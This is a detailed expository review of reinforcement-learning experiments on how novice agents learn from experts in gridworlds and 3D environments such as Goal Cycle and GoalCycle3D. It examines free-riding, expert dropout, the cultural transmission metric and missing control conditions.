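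Neither the experts nor the prediction loss was enough alone. The lone novices had the prediction loss but no expert to observe, and the plain PPO novices learned nothing useful from the experts around them. Training the network to reproduce the current observation also helped, so part of the benefit may come from making it represent what it sees, including other agents. The researchers think prediction did better because it also teaches the network how the environment changes and how the expert behaves.

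The 2021 paper is inconsistent about which runs beat the experts. In a figure caption, the researchers write that four out of five runs with the reconstruction loss did, but in the text they write that a majority of the runs with the prediction loss did. The caption seems to have the wrong label, and the count almost certainly belongs to the prediction loss. In the caption of the 2020 version, Ndousse and colleagues attribute the four runs to that loss, and in the 2021 appendix they use the reconstruction label for agents that they describe as predicting the next state.

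Four of the five runs with the prediction loss succeeded, while none of the plain PPO runs did. The sample is small, but by Fisher's exact test, a split at least this uneven would occur about 5% of the time if the loss had no effect. This is reasonable evidence that the prediction loss helped novices earn reward beside experts, but it doesn't show whether they did so by following the experts or by discovering the reward themselves.

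The researchers also trained novices beside imperfect experts. These novices still earned more than agents trained alone, but only one run in five exceeded its experts. Weaker experts should be easier to beat, so novices that worked out the order for themselves should have beaten them more often. Novices that followed would do worse, because their return depends on how well the expert performs. The result is therefore weak evidence that the novices were following. A difference as large as four in five against one in five would occur by chance about 20% of the time, and poor experts may also be worse to learn from.

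*An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* later tested the prediction loss and found no benefit. The novices collected resources and made tools in a world modelled on Minecraft, with up to 22 achievements to complete. Even novices that never saw the expert performed nearly as well as it did, so they had almost nothing to gain from learning from it. The experiment was therefore a weak test of whether the loss can help novices learn from experts.

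The researchers instead suspected that the problem was distance, because their agents rarely stayed within sight of one another. A novice can learn about other agents from the loss only when it can see them. When the researchers added a bonus for staying close, the agents learned to follow each other but earned less reward from the environment. In a separate experiment without experts, agents using a crafting table chose one built by another agent more than 90% of the time. Other agents can therefore raise a novice's score by leaving useful things behind, even if the novice learns nothing from watching them.

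### How a novice can beat its expert

In Goal Cycle, a novice can earn more reward than its expert without having mastered the task. Ndousse and colleagues observed that it can do this by letting the expert take the risks.

Suppose a novice follows an expert on a three-goal board. It starts at the same goal as the expert, and afterwards steps on a goal only if it has just seen the expert earn a reward there. It can recognise a penalty because the expert turns red. The expert's first guess about the order is right half the time. When the guess is right, both agents earn 1 point. When it is wrong, the expert loses 1.5 points and the novice loses nothing. If the novice keeps up for the rest of the episode, it finishes 0.75 points ahead of the expert on average, without working out the order or needing to know that there is one.

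A simple way to detect this would be to count penalties in records from ordinary training, with the experts still present. Even the best agent working alone incurs a penalty in about half of all three-goal episodes, so a novice that earns a high return but almost never incurs one is probably getting the order from the expert.

Borsa and colleagues found the same behaviour in a simpler task. Two fruits looked identical, but one was worth 1 point and the other −0.1. The expert did not know which was which, so it picked one at random and changed colour to show whether it had chosen well. A lone novice with memory tried one fruit and, if it was bad, went on to the other, averaging 0.95 points. A novice with an expert learned to wait, watch the expert's colour and then take the good fruit, scoring 1 point. On these figures, waiting gained only 0.05 points per episode, but the novice still learned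 to do it from reward. It scored higher than the expert, whose random pick was worth 0.45 on average, but it no longer found out for itself which fruit was good.

The advantage can be much larger in longer tasks. In *Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding*, Jung, Kannan and Lutz (2018) studied the multi-armed bandit, a problem where an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards. They measured *regret*, how much less the agent earns than if it had always chosen the best option. An agent that learns alone has to keep trying the other options occasionally, so even with a good strategy its regret grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds. That logarithm doubles between round 1,000 and round 1,000,000, for example.

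Jung and colleagues proved that the regret of a "free rider" watching a successful agent can stay below a fixed limit, however long the task continues. The free rider doesn't need to see the other agent's rewards. It only needs to know how often that agent chooses each option, because a successful agent ends up choosing the best one most of the time. The free rider therefore earns more in the long run than the agent it watches, but depends on that agent for all of its exploration.

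The size of the penalty also affects what novices learn. When Ndousse and colleagues trained novices beside experts with no penalty for wrong goals, the novices had little reason to use the experts. Their scores on four-goal boards were similar to the experts', so they seem to have learned to solve the task on their own, much as the experts did. A large penalty makes experts more useful to novices, but it also means that a high return is weaker evidence that a novice can explore on its own.

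Keßler and colleagues ran into a related problem when tuning their simulated learners. They chose settings for the learners that used an expert to maximize reward in the ten episodes when the expert was present. At first, these settings included the learning rates, which control how much a learner changes in response to its own experience. The tuning repeatedly led to low rates, which left the learners dependent on the expert and performing poorly after it was gone. They had to set the rates to values that worked for agents learning alone.

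## Experiments that remove the experts or change the environment

The returns that novices earned alongside experts in Goal Cycle could not show whether the novices were following the experts or working out the task themselves. Ndousse and colleagues therefore also measured how novices scored alone on three-goal boards, and moved trained novices into new environments with new experts.

### One novice tested alone

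Ndousse and colleagues ran the solo test on one of the five novices that had trained with the prediction loss beside experts. A typical run lasted 1.5 million episodes of 250 steps. At intervals during the run, they measured the novice's return in three settings: three-goal boards with the experts, three-goal boards without them, and four-goal boards with a new set of experts. The novice trained only in the first setting.

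They then repeated the run from about episode 500,000 with a different mix of episodes. This second version of the novice spent 75% of its episodes alone and 25% with experts.

| Test | Before about 500,000 episodes | Later, experts in every training episode | Later, 75% of training episodes alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three goals, experts present | Rising | High | About as high |
| Three goals, no experts | Good | Falls | Stays good |
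| Four goals, new experts present | Poor | Good | About as good |

The middle column shows the main result, which is that the novice's solo score fell as its return beside its experts rose. A researcher who saw only the training returns would have concluded that the novice was still improving at the task.

The novice's solo score seems to have fallen because it switched from exploring for itself to relying on experts. A general deterioration of the network is unlikely, because the novice's four-goal score rose at about the same time. A method that finds the order of three goals does not work on four, so the novice could do well there only by using the new experts. The researchers also saw that it avoided exploring when it was alone, although it may still have been able to find the order.

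Early in the run, before the decline, the novice did well alone on three goals and badly on four, even with competent agents in view. The experts it trained with had the same strengths and weaknesses. This is the best evidence in the 2021 paper that a novice had something like the experts' skill. At that point in training, the novice's return beside the experts was still lower than it later became.

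All of this evidence comes from a single run with one novice. Ndousse and colleagues describe the decline as a trade-off that affects novices always trained with experts, but the other four novices might have behaved differently.

Govoni and Romanczuk's navigation experiments show how much runs can differ. The researchers trained 40 agents in each condition and tested them with no other agents in the arena. When at least three training companions knew the way to the hidden patch, about a third of the agents still learned to navigate independently, and the rest became followers or hybrids. The followers hardly left their starting positions when they were alone, although this task had no penalties for reaching wrong goals while exploring. So Ndousse's novice was probably not unusual in waiting for others, but one run cannot show how common this behavior is among novices in Goal Cycle.

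### What solo practice preserved

The version of the novice with solo practice kept its solo score at little or no cost to its other two scores.

However, three-quarters of this version's later training was on three-goal boards without experts, so the solo test measured how well it did a task it had practised, not whether its skill transferred. Only the four-goal boards were still new to it, and those had experts.

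The timing of the switch also limits the conclusion. The researchers introduced solo episodes at about the point where the other version's solo score began to fall, so the result shows that practice can preserve a skill the novice still has. Someone with a fully trained follower would want to know whether practice can restore the skill after another million episodes of following, which this result doesn't show.

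Ndousse and colleagues report that, when tested alone, the novice with solo practice did better than agents that had trained only alone. Those agents were easy to beat because they never got past one goal. A more demanding comparison, with the experts' solo score on the same boards, would show how close the novice came to the experts' skill.

The researchers acknowledge that they did not thoroughly explore ways of combining solitary and social training. One run with one ratio of the two gives little idea of how much solo practice a novice needs, or whether it should come early or late.

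### New environments with new experts

The transfer tests compared four kinds of agent, all trained on three-goal boards or on recordings of them. The *social learners* had trained with the prediction loss alongside experts, and the *solo learners* had trained with the same loss but without experts. The *cloned agents* had learned by behavioural cloning. The fourth kind were the original three-goal experts.

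The researchers placed these agents in four-goal Goal Cycle, Four Rooms and Maze without further training. Each environment contained at least one expert that had mastered it. In Four Rooms, the goal was in one of sixteen corner tiles, and the reward for reaching it fell linearly from 1 at the start of the episode to 0 at the end.

Ndousse and colleagues present the scores as bar charts and describe the results in general terms:

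| Agent | Four goals | Four Rooms | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social learners | High | High, above the original experts | Above the original experts |
| Solo learners | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| Cloned agents | Below the original experts | Below the original experts | Below the original experts |
| Original three-goal experts | Large negative returns | Moderately good | Poor |

The rules of the game help to explain why the experts, who were so good with three goals, had negative returns with four. Suppose the correct order is 0, 1, 2, 3, and an expert treats three of the four goals as the whole circuit. If each goal it touches determines which goal should come next, the loop 0, 1, 2 and back to 0 earns two rewards and a penalty, a net gain of 0.5 per lap. The same loop in reverse incurs three penalties and loses 4.5. Every other set of three goals gives the same two totals, so no three-goal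 loop avoids penalties. Reversing direction after a penalty is the right response on a three-goal board, but here it would move the expert from the better loop to the worse one.

A less skilled agent could easily beat the experts on this board. If the solo learners still stopped after one goal, they would score about 1, which is poor compared with the social learners' score but much better than a large negative return.

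All of these results come from the same one of the four tests, the one with a new environment and an expert present. The social learners' high scores show that they could use the behaviour of experts they had never met. In a further test in Maze, the researchers added two agents that moved at random. The social learners still did better than the other kinds of agent, so they were apparently not just following whatever moved.

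The comparison is weaker evidence of the agents' skill at the tasks themselves. The new experts were present for all the agents, but only the social learners had learned in training to use such help. The solo learners had never seen another agent in training, and the cloned agents had copied experts who were skilled at finding the order themselves. Ndousse and colleagues conclude that social learning may be generally useful for improving transfer. The evidence supports this for environments that contain a competent agent to learn from, but it does not show which kind of agent would do best without the new experts.

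The selection of runs may also have favoured the social learners. In the November 2020 draft, Ndousse and colleagues averaged only the best three of five runs for each bar in the chart, with 640 test episodes per run. This average is a reasonable measure of what a successful social learner can do, but it overstates the score to expect from a new run, because some novices had failed to learn anything useful from the experts in training. In the 2021 version, the caption refers to the mean of "multiple seeds" and the chart shows the score of each run.

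### The missing combination

Ndousse and colleagues do not report the strictest test, which would put a trained novice in a new environment with no expert at any time. Their solo test used the original three-goal task, and experts were present in their tests in new environments. They write at one point that their agents perform better in "solo transfer environments", but the result they cite is the solo score on three-goal boards.

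The original experts had not learned the task by following anyone, so they probably made little use of the new experts, and their transfer scores should be close to solo scores. If so, a novice with the same skill should get similar scores when tested alone, including the failure on four goals.

Later studies have come closer to testing agents in new environments without experts. In *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, DeepMind tested agents on unfamiliar tasks and removed the expert partway through the episode, so the agents could still have earned reward by remembering what the expert had done.

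Cook and colleagues also combined new tasks with a disappearing expert, but they studied whether skill could build up over several generations of agents. One of their environments, Goal Sequence, is a 7-by-7 gridworld based on Goal Cycle. Agents must visit goals in a hidden order that does not simply repeat, so there is always more to find. An episode consists of four attempts of 30 steps, and the order and goal positions stay the same throughout.

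During training, the novice watched an *oracle*, an expert that could see the hidden order but sometimes acted on false information. In the tests, the researchers used new orders and replaced the oracle with the best agent from the previous generation. Each generation started with an empty memory. As in training, the agent being watched gradually faded from view and was invisible on the last attempt. The network's weights stayed fixed, so any improvement had to come from what agents remembered within the episode.

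Returns rose over the generations and exceeded those of agents that had the same total number of attempts in a single lifetime. But within a generation, scores usually dropped slightly on the last attempt or two, when the agent was mostly or entirely alone. Cook and colleagues concluded that their agents could recall most of the order but were "still somewhat over-reliant on demonstrations". The drop is a useful measure of that reliance, but the score on the last attempt still partly reflects how well the agents remembered the order.

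The first generation is closer to the missing test. It had no competent predecessor, so the agent it watched also started each attempt with an empty memory. Any part of the order it found had to come from trial and error on a sequence it had never seen. However, it still had another agent to watch, and the new sequences came from the same family as the training sequences. A change from three goals to four would be a harder test of the method.

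Later generations also discover some things themselves, even though they had someone to watch. This is clearest in a second environment, Memory Sequence, where an agent predicts the digits of a hidden sequence one at a time and an attempt ends at the first mistake. If an agent gets further than every agent it watched, it must have found the extra digits itself. In Goal Cycle, by contrast, a novice can beat its expert just by letting the expert take the penalties. Luck still plays a part in Memory Sequence, since a blind guess among the three possible digits was right a third of the time.

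Cook and colleagues also varied how reliable the oracle was. In Memory Sequence, agents trained with very accurate oracles later made less progress over the generations. The researchers think these agents relied too much on others and learned too little about exploring. Agents trained with very unreliable oracles also did poorly, because they did not learn to use other agents at all. Ndousse and colleagues had found that novices got more reward beside better experts. The two findings are compatible, because a better expert can increase a novice's reward while the expert is present but also give the novice less reason to explore.

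Keßler and colleagues changed the task when they removed the expert. Their boards had four reward sites, worth 0, 25, 50 and 75 points. In one experiment they swapped the values of two sites, and in another they moved the starting positions one tile towards the corners. They again compared the results with those of learners that had never had an expert.

The performance of learners that moved towards the expert but built no map of the board collapsed in both experiments, as it had when only the expert was removed. Learners with a map recovered after the values were swapped. After the starting position changed, they stayed ahead of lone learners with a map throughout the test. Following an expert had therefore given them knowledge they could use from new starting positions.

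These experiments remove the expert and change the environment together, and they have a proper control group. But they do not measure zero-shot transfer, because the learners kept learning during all ten test episodes. In the swap experiment they had to keep learning, since no agent could know that two values had changed until it visited the sites. The changes were also small. Keßler and colleagues list the fixed walls as a limitation, because only a change in the layout would show whether learners had acquired deeper knowledge of how such boards work.

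### Did the solo skill come from the experts?

Ndousse and colleagues claim that mixed training lets agents use social learning "to gain skills that they can deploy when alone". The novice with solo practice could do the three-goal task by itself, but it is harder to establish that it gained this skill from the experts, because it had also practised alone. If its run lasted the usual 1.5 million episodes, about 750,000 of them were solo.

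The solo learners had the same network and the same prediction loss but never found the full strategy, so something about the experts' presence probably helped. However, this compares five failures with one success, and the success was a run the researchers had chosen to follow.

A common way to isolate the effect of watching an expert is to make the expert invisible. In *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning*, the control agents shared their world with experts they could not see. This was necessary because the experts built tools that anyone could use, so removing the experts would also have removed the tools. In Goal Cycle, agents can walk through one another and the goals are not used up, so an invisible expert would not affect the novice. The solo learners already serve as that control.

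The solo learners' results cannot show how the experts helped. The novice may have learned the procedure by watching it: try a goal, notice the result, and choose the next goal accordingly. Or the experts may only have made the early stages of learning easier. A novice that trails an expert collects rewards at its second and third goals, so it learns that goals after the first are worth visiting. It might then work out the rest by trial and error.

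The experts' own training makes the second possibility plausible. They had no expert to copy, but their penalty for mistakes started small. In one example, an agent trained for 81,920 episodes with a penalty of 0.5 before the researchers raised it to 1. Agents can therefore discover the skill without a teacher if the penalty is small at first. The presence of experts may have helped the novice in the same way as a smaller penalty.

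Cook and colleagues ran a second, better-controlled set of experiments, in which each generation trained a new network from scratch. Agents could always see the previous generation at the start of training and never at the end, so the final agents had to act alone. In Goal Sequence, they did better than a single agent that trained for as long as four generations combined, so the amount of practice cannot explain the difference.

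Starting again with a new network could explain some of the improvement, because networks that train for a long time can get stuck in behavior they learned early. The researchers checked this in Memory Sequence by resetting part of the network during training. Resetting helped agents that learned alone, but combining it with watching earlier generations worked better than either alone, so watching others seems to have helped too. However, the hidden sequence stayed the same throughout training, so an agent could succeed by learning that one sequence. The results are therefore good evidence that agents can retain a solution they learned from others, but much weaker evidence that they can learn a method for finding new ones.

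For Goal Cycle, the most informative control group would be novices whose companions visit the goals in a random order. These novices would follow the same training schedule as the others throughout, including the later stage when 75% of episodes are solo. They would see other agents moving between goals and sometimes earning rewards, but those agents would have no skill to pass on. If novices trained with real experts learned to find the order alone and the control group did not, the experts' knowledge made the difference.

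Govoni and Romanczuk used a similar control, with companions that walked at random. Their agents typically became dependent on others only if at least two companions knew the way, regardless of how many random walkers were present. The researchers could therefore attribute the dependence to the companions' knowledge rather than their presence alone.

A second control group would train alone but start with a small penalty, as the experts did. If these agents reached the same solo score as the novices trained with experts, the experts would have provided only an easier start. Each group would need many runs. Testing every group alone on four-goal boards and in Maze would also supply the missing combination of a new environment and no experts.

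## Experiments that remove the expert partway through an episode

Ndousse and colleagues varied whether an episode had an expert at all, while DeepMind researchers in the GoalCycle3D study removed the expert partway through an episode. An agent that can only follow stops scoring once the expert is gone. If an agent keeps scoring, it may be remembering what the expert did or finding the solution itself, and researchers can tell which only from its score in episodes that never had an expert.

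### A bot that knows the answer

The goals in GoalCycle3D are coloured spheres in a square landscape measuring 16 to 37 metres on each side. The ground may be bumpy, and the landscape may include obstacles to walk around or jump over. The agent senses its surroundings through a simulated laser scanner with a grid of 14 by 14 rays. Its network also receives the reward from the previous step, which provides the information needed to detect a wrong sphere. Each episode lasts 1,800 steps and has new sphere positions and a new order.

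The expert is a scripted bot. The software gives it the correct order, so it never has to search, and a built-in route-finder takes it from one sphere to the next. In a sample game with four spheres, the bot scored about 20 points.

Bhoopchand and colleagues tested their agents on "probe tasks" that were held out from training. These took place in worlds 32 metres across, larger than any in the best agent's training. The researchers also replaced the bot with recordings of a human expert, a team member who knew the correct order and played each task alone. The agent could see the replayed expert but not bump into it. Unlike the bot, the human took a few seconds to start moving and varied the path from lap to lap. All the recordings came from one player, so the researchers make no claim about how well their agents would learn from people in general.

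### Hiding the expert

The researchers hide the bot from the agent's observations, a procedure they call *expert dropout*. In their tests, the bot is visible throughout the episode, not at all, or only during the first half.

In training, the bot usually switches between visible and invisible at random, with a fixed probability at each step. The best agent's training began with a probability of 20 in 1,800, so each visible or invisible stretch lasted 90 steps on average. The researchers later let the probability range from 2 to 40 in 1,800, which gave average stretches of 900 to 45 steps. Whatever the probability, the bot is invisible about half the time in the long run. An agent that only follows the bot earns nothing during those stretches, so an agent that remembers the route earns more reward.

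Besides a network with memory, the agents needed training that encouraged them to notice the bot. The researchers therefore added the *attention loss*, a training objective for predicting the bot's position relative to the agent. Unlike the prediction loss that Ndousse and colleagues used, it covers only the bot's current position. It switches off when the bot is invisible, and the agent does not need it after training.

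### The cultural transmission metric

To measure how much an agent gains from an expert, the researchers defined a *cultural transmission* (CT) metric:

$$\text{CT} = \frac{(A_{\text{full}} - A_{\text{solo}}) + (A_{\text{half}} - A_{\text{solo}})}{2E}$$

$E$ is the expert's total score in an episode. $A_{\text{full}}$ is the agent's score when the expert is present throughout, $A_{\text{half}}$ is its score when the expert leaves halfway, and $A_{\text{solo}}$ is its score with no expert. All three scores come from the same trained agent, with no further training between tests. The first bracket is the agent's gain from an expert that stays, and the second is its gain from an expert that leaves. CT is the average of the two gains divided by the expert's score.

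The formula is easier to interpret if we assume that the expert scores at a steady pace, which is roughly true of an agent walking in circles. Let $f$ be the agent's pace beside the expert, as a fraction of the expert's own pace. Let $r$ be its pace after the expert has left, and $s$ its pace in an episode without an expert. Then $A_{\text{full}} = fE$, $A_{\text{half}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(f + r)E$ and $A_{\text{solo}} = sE$, and the formula becomes

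$$\text{CT} = \tfrac{3}{4}f + \tfrac{1}{4}r - s$$

The researchers give three reference values for CT. An independent agent makes no use of the expert, so $f$, $r$ and $s$ are equal and CT is 0. A pure follower matches the expert while it is present and scores nothing when it is absent, so $f = 1$, $r = s = 0$ and CT is 0.75. An agent that follows and then recalls perfectly, but scores nothing without a demonstration, has $f = r = 1$ and $s = 0$, so CT is 1.

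In the simplified formula, following the expert counts three times as much as recall, so an agent can get three-quarters of the way to a perfect score without remembering anything.

### Different agents with the same score

The table gives CT for six imaginary agents, with their scores as fractions of $E$.

| Agent | $A_{\text{full}}$ | $A_{\text{half}}$ | $A_{\text{solo}}$ | CT |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
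| Has learned nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fully independent | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Pure follower | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Follows and recalls imperfectly | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Follower that loses points when alone | 1 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.9 |
| Follows and recalls perfectly | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

CT measures how much an agent benefits from an expert, so an agent that has learned nothing and an agent that has mastered the task both score 0. CT therefore cannot show whether an agent has the skill of discovery, and an agent's CT will fall as it acquires that skill.

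The two agents that score 0.75 also behave very differently after the expert leaves. The pure follower earns nothing more. The imperfect agent earns 0.4 in the first half of the episode and 0.3 in the second, which is three-quarters of its earlier pace. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* acknowledges that such different agents can get the same score and gives this as a reason for its more detailed tests of recall.

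The follower that loses points when alone illustrates a problem that the researchers do not discuss. In GoalCycle3D, agents lose points for entering wrong spheres, so a solo score can be negative, and subtracting a negative number raises CT. For a perfect follower with no recall, CT is $0.75(1 - s)$, where $s$ is its solo score as a fraction of the expert's score. If it loses points equal to a third of the expert's score when alone, its CT is 1, the same as for perfect recall.

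Researchers should therefore report the solo score alongside CT. It distinguishes an agent that has learned nothing from one that needs no help, and it shows when blunders have inflated CT. $A_{\text{full}}$ and $A_{\text{half}}$ are also worth reporting, because a pure follower and an agent with imperfect recall both score zero alone. All three numbers are already needed to calculate CT.

### Four phases of training

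The most informative training run in the study used a simple task, with four spheres on flat, empty ground. (The 2022 preprint gives the world as 16 metres across and the 2023 journal article as 20.) Bhoopchand and colleagues tracked the agent's score and its CT, and identified four phases:

| Phase | Agent's score | CT | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Little improvement | Low | Learns to move and explores |
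| 2 | Rises | Rises to 0.75 | Follows the bot |
| 3 | Keeps rising | Approaches 1 | Also remembers the order after the bot disappears |
| 4 | Keeps rising | Falls back towards 0 | Finds the order without the bot |

In phase 4, a falling CT could mean that the agent was losing its ability to learn from the bot. The score rules this out. Rearranging the definition gives

$$A_{\text{solo}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(A_{\text{full}} + A_{\text{half}}\big) - \text{CT} \times E$$

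so when CT is close to 0, the solo score is about the average of the other two. An agent that scores highly with the bot must then score highly without it. Videos of the agent agree with this reading. It tried out spheres, used the results to infer the order, and then went round faster than the bot. The bot was easy to beat on speed because its script sent it through the centre of every sphere, when touching the edge was enough.

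This is strong evidence that an agent trained beside an expert can go on to learn discovery. Ndousse's novice instead went from a good solo score to dependence on its experts. Its experts were present in every episode, while the DeepMind agent regularly had to play without the bot, so the opposite results fit what Ndousse and colleagues found when they gave their novice solo practice. The DeepMind game also discouraged solo exploration much less. Two of the three remaining spheres are acceptable as the second step, so a random guess gains a third of a point on average, whereas a random guess on Ndousse's three-goal board loses points on average.

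Bhoopchand and colleagues argue that the early phases were necessary, and that social learning is a "bridge" to discovery. Their evidence is that agents trained without ever seeing the bot learned to avoid the spheres altogether and scored nothing. But those agents trained with five spheres instead of four, which makes the comparison less convincing. With five, a random order is right one time in twelve instead of one in three, and a random second step gains nothing on average. An agent trained alone with four spheres would be a fairer control, because that task might be easy enough to learn without the bot.

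### Keeping the agent dependent

The researchers then took steps to prevent phase 4 because they wanted to study learning from others, and an agent that can find the order alone has little reason to learn from anyone. According to the preprint, they had to keep the training tasks hard enough that social learning always outperformed independence.

They did this with *automatic domain randomisation*, which widens the range of training tasks as an agent improves. It controlled seven properties of the task, including the size of the world, the density of obstacles and the speed of the bot. A range expanded when the agent's CT at its edge rose above 0.85 and contracted when that CT fell below 0.75. Training took more than 300 hours. The gradual increase mattered, because agents that started with the hardest settings barely learned, and agents that trained on a random mixture of settings reached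 only about half the CT in complex worlds.

CT falls both when an agent becomes worse at learning from the bot and when it begins to discover orders alone. Because CT controls training, the rule would make the tasks easier in either case. For an agent that had begun to discover orders alone, easier tasks would further reduce its need for the bot.

The resulting agent produced the study's main results on recall and generalisation. When the researchers ran it in an episode with no bot, it could not solve the task. They had not set out to teach it discovery, so this does not count against their method, but the agent's results are evidence only about following and recall.

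### What expert dropout adds

To isolate the effect of dropout, the researchers trained agents with and without it on games with five spheres, using ten random seeds for each kind. The agents without dropout always had the bot in view. The researchers treat them as a stand-in for the 2021 method of Ndousse and colleagues, although the learning algorithm and prediction objective differed.

The agents without dropout could not remember anything, but they scored higher early in training, as expected of agents that can rely on the bot at every step. The agents with dropout reached a higher CT, both in training and on the probe tasks, so comparing only the early training scores would have been misleading.

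When the team removed any one of the other ingredients (the memory, the attention loss or the bot), the agents scored no points and had an average CT of 0. The independent agent in phase 4 was also approaching a CT of 0, so the study contains both kinds of agent that CT cannot distinguish, those that score no points and those that work independently.

### How long recall lasts

To test recall directly, the researchers ran very long episodes, each divided into ten trials of 900 steps. They used both the bot and the recorded human as the expert, which was present only in the first trial. The spheres stayed where they were and the agent kept its memory, so the demonstration contained everything it needed for the other nine trials.

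The agent trained without dropout could not continue once the expert left. The best agent trained with dropout continued through the next trial and scored well for several more. Its training episodes lasted only 1,800 steps, or two trials, so it could remember an order for longer than training required.

Two results suggest that the agent kept scoring by remembering the order rather than discovering it. The agent failed when no bot had shown it the order, and it repeated incorrect routes that the bot had demonstrated, which an agent working out the order for itself would not do.

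It is less clear whether the agent remembered the order of the spheres or only a path over the ground. Bhoopchand and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest moving the spheres when the expert disappears, while keeping the order the same. An agent that remembered the order could use the colours to find the spheres in their new positions, while one that remembered only a path would walk to where they used to be.

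### Recall in new worlds

On the probe tasks with four spheres and no obstacles, the best agent's CT reached 0.85. Bhoopchand and colleagues note in their supplement that their best agents had never trained with four spheres, so the number of spheres, the size of the world and the human demonstrator were all new. CT was lower with five spheres in these larger worlds.

Agents with quite different abilities can have a CT of 0.85. One might follow and recall at 85% of the expert's pace. Another might follow perfectly but recall at 40% of the expert's pace. A third might do both perfectly and also earn 15% of the expert's score when alone.

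Other figures in the supplement illustrate the second possibility. In a sample game with four spheres, a bot that went round the whole circuit scored 20.4 points on average, and one that repeated only three of the spheres scored 8.6. An agent that followed the expert perfectly and then remembered only three of the four spheres would therefore have a CT of about 0.86. The long recall tests, which used the same four-sphere worlds, suggest that the agent remembered more than that, but the CT value alone does not show it.

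To survey a wider range of worlds, the researchers used a simpler measure. The bot was present for 900 steps and absent for the next 900. They divided the agent's score over the whole episode by the bot's score while present. In the notation used for CT, this *normalised score* is $f + r$. A perfect follower with no recall scores 1, and an agent that also recalls perfectly scores 2. Following and recall now count equally. But the researchers did not subtract the solo score, so an agent that ignored the bot and found the order quickly could also score close to 2. The measure tests recall fairly here only because this agent could not solve the task alone.

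| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Five spheres, flat and empty world | Perfect recall, however often the route crossed itself |
| Four spheres | Strong recall |
| Six spheres, route that never crosses itself | Strong recall |
| Six spheres, route with many crossings | Perfect following, but weaker recall |
| Larger worlds | Score falls gradually |
| Terrain and obstacles both well beyond the training range | Score below 1: near-perfect following, no recall |

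The agent had trained with five spheres. It could still recall the demonstration in some unfamiliar games and most unfamiliar worlds, but in the hardest conditions it could only follow the bot. The agent needs only the bot's current position to follow it, but must remember the whole circuit to repeat it from recall. In a large world, one lap takes more steps, so the agent has to remember the start of the demonstration for longer. The researchers suggest that more training, a larger memory, and training the memory over stretches longer than the 800 steps they used might help.

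In the hardest worlds, the agent followed the bot almost perfectly. If the researchers had tested it only with the bot present, it would have appeared to have mastered the task. Removing the bot halfway through the episode showed that the agent did not recall what the bot had demonstrated.

### Recalling an answer and finding one

Most of the difficulty in GoalCycle3D is finding the right order. An agent that has watched the bot can skip this search and repeat a sequence of positions or colours, so even perfect recall doesn't show that the agent can find the order itself.

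The bot doesn't search for the order either, because the software supplies it and the bot's script has no method for finding one. A novice that remembers the circuit has therefore learned nearly everything the bot demonstrated, which was how to go round a known circuit efficiently. Whether the novice has "the expert's skill" depends on what the expert can do, and this expert can only follow an order it is given.

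Ndousse's experts had to search, so the novice could have learned the procedure by watching them. The agent that reached phase 4 in GoalCycle3D could not have copied its search from the bot, because the bot never demonstrated one. Bhoopchand and colleagues likewise write that social learning was not enough by itself and that the agent also needed reinforcement learning. The bot may have taught the agent that circuits exist and are worth completing, but the agent learned how to find them through trial and error.

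An expert that already knows the answer also sets an unfair standard for solo scores. Each wrong sphere puts an agent 2 points behind the bot, because the agent loses a point where the bot gains one. If a capable agent enters two wrong spheres before it settles on the order, it scores about 16 when the bot scores 20, or 80% of $E$. A better standard would be an agent that has to search for the order but does so as efficiently as possible.

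These experiments, too, lack the strictest test, which is to put a novice alone in a new environment. The agent that learned discovery did so on the kind of task it trained on, and the agent tested across many new worlds depended on a demonstration. Testing the phase 4 agent alone with five or six spheres would show whether its method of discovery works beyond the four-sphere game.

### The metric in an open world

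*An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* reused the CT metric in its Minecraft-like world, for novices trained with and without the auxiliary prediction loss from the 2021 paper. One group scored −0.056 and the other −0.010, but the paper is inconsistent about which is which. The text gives −0.010 as the score with the loss, while a table caption gives −0.056.

The scores in the same table settle the question. They are average numbers of achievements per episode:

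| Condition | Without the loss | With the loss |
|---|---:|---:|
| Expert visible throughout | 14.44 | 15.44 |
| Expert visible for the first 50 steps | 14.68 | 15.12 |
| Expert never visible (solo) | 15.44 | — |
| Expert's own score | 15.84 | 15.84 |

The researchers list only one solo score. Using it for both calculations gives

$$\text{CT}_{\text{without}} = \frac{(14.44 - 15.44) + (14.68 - 15.44)}{2 \times 15.84} \approx -0.056$$

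$$\text{CT}_{\text{with}} = \frac{(15.44 - 15.44) + (15.12 - 15.44)}{2 \times 15.84} \approx -0.010$$

The text is therefore right, and the caption swaps the two values. This hardly matters for the conclusion, because each value has an uncertainty of about 0.08 and both are compatible with 0.

Here a CT near 0 does not mean that the agents had learned nothing, because the solo score of 15.44 is 97% of the expert's. If the novices that could see the expert had matched its score exactly in both conditions, CT would still have been only

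$$\frac{15.84 - 15.44}{15.84} \approx 0.025$$

which is well within the uncertainty. The experiment could have detected a benefit only if watching the expert had made novices considerably better than the expert itself. A harder task, or a test early in training when the solo score was still low, would have left more room for a benefit to appear.

The metric also measures something different in the open-world study. Its three scores came from agents trained separately under each condition, whereas in GoalCycle3D they came from one trained agent in three kinds of episode. The comparison therefore shows whether training with a visible expert produces a higher-scoring agent, not how much a given agent relies on the expert during an episode.

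The reference value of 0.75 for a pure follower does not apply to the open world either. It is based on an agent earning half its points in each half of the episode, which is roughly what happens when the agent walks in circles. In the open world, each achievement counts only once per episode, and the expert vanished after 50 steps. A follower might complete many of the easy achievements in that time or hardly any, and its CT would depend on how many it completed.

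The scores with a briefly visible expert are more useful on their own. Those novices could not see the expert for the rest of the episode and still completed about 15 achievements, so they did not need to keep following it. However, they could still use any tools it left behind.

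## Experiments that change what the expert demonstrates

When an agent's score collapses after an expert leaves, the agent must have depended on the expert, but the collapse does not show what for. The agent may have relied on the expert for the direction of the next goal, for the whole circuit, or only for the presence of another agent, and removing the expert takes away all three. To separate these possibilities, researchers can keep the expert and change what it does.

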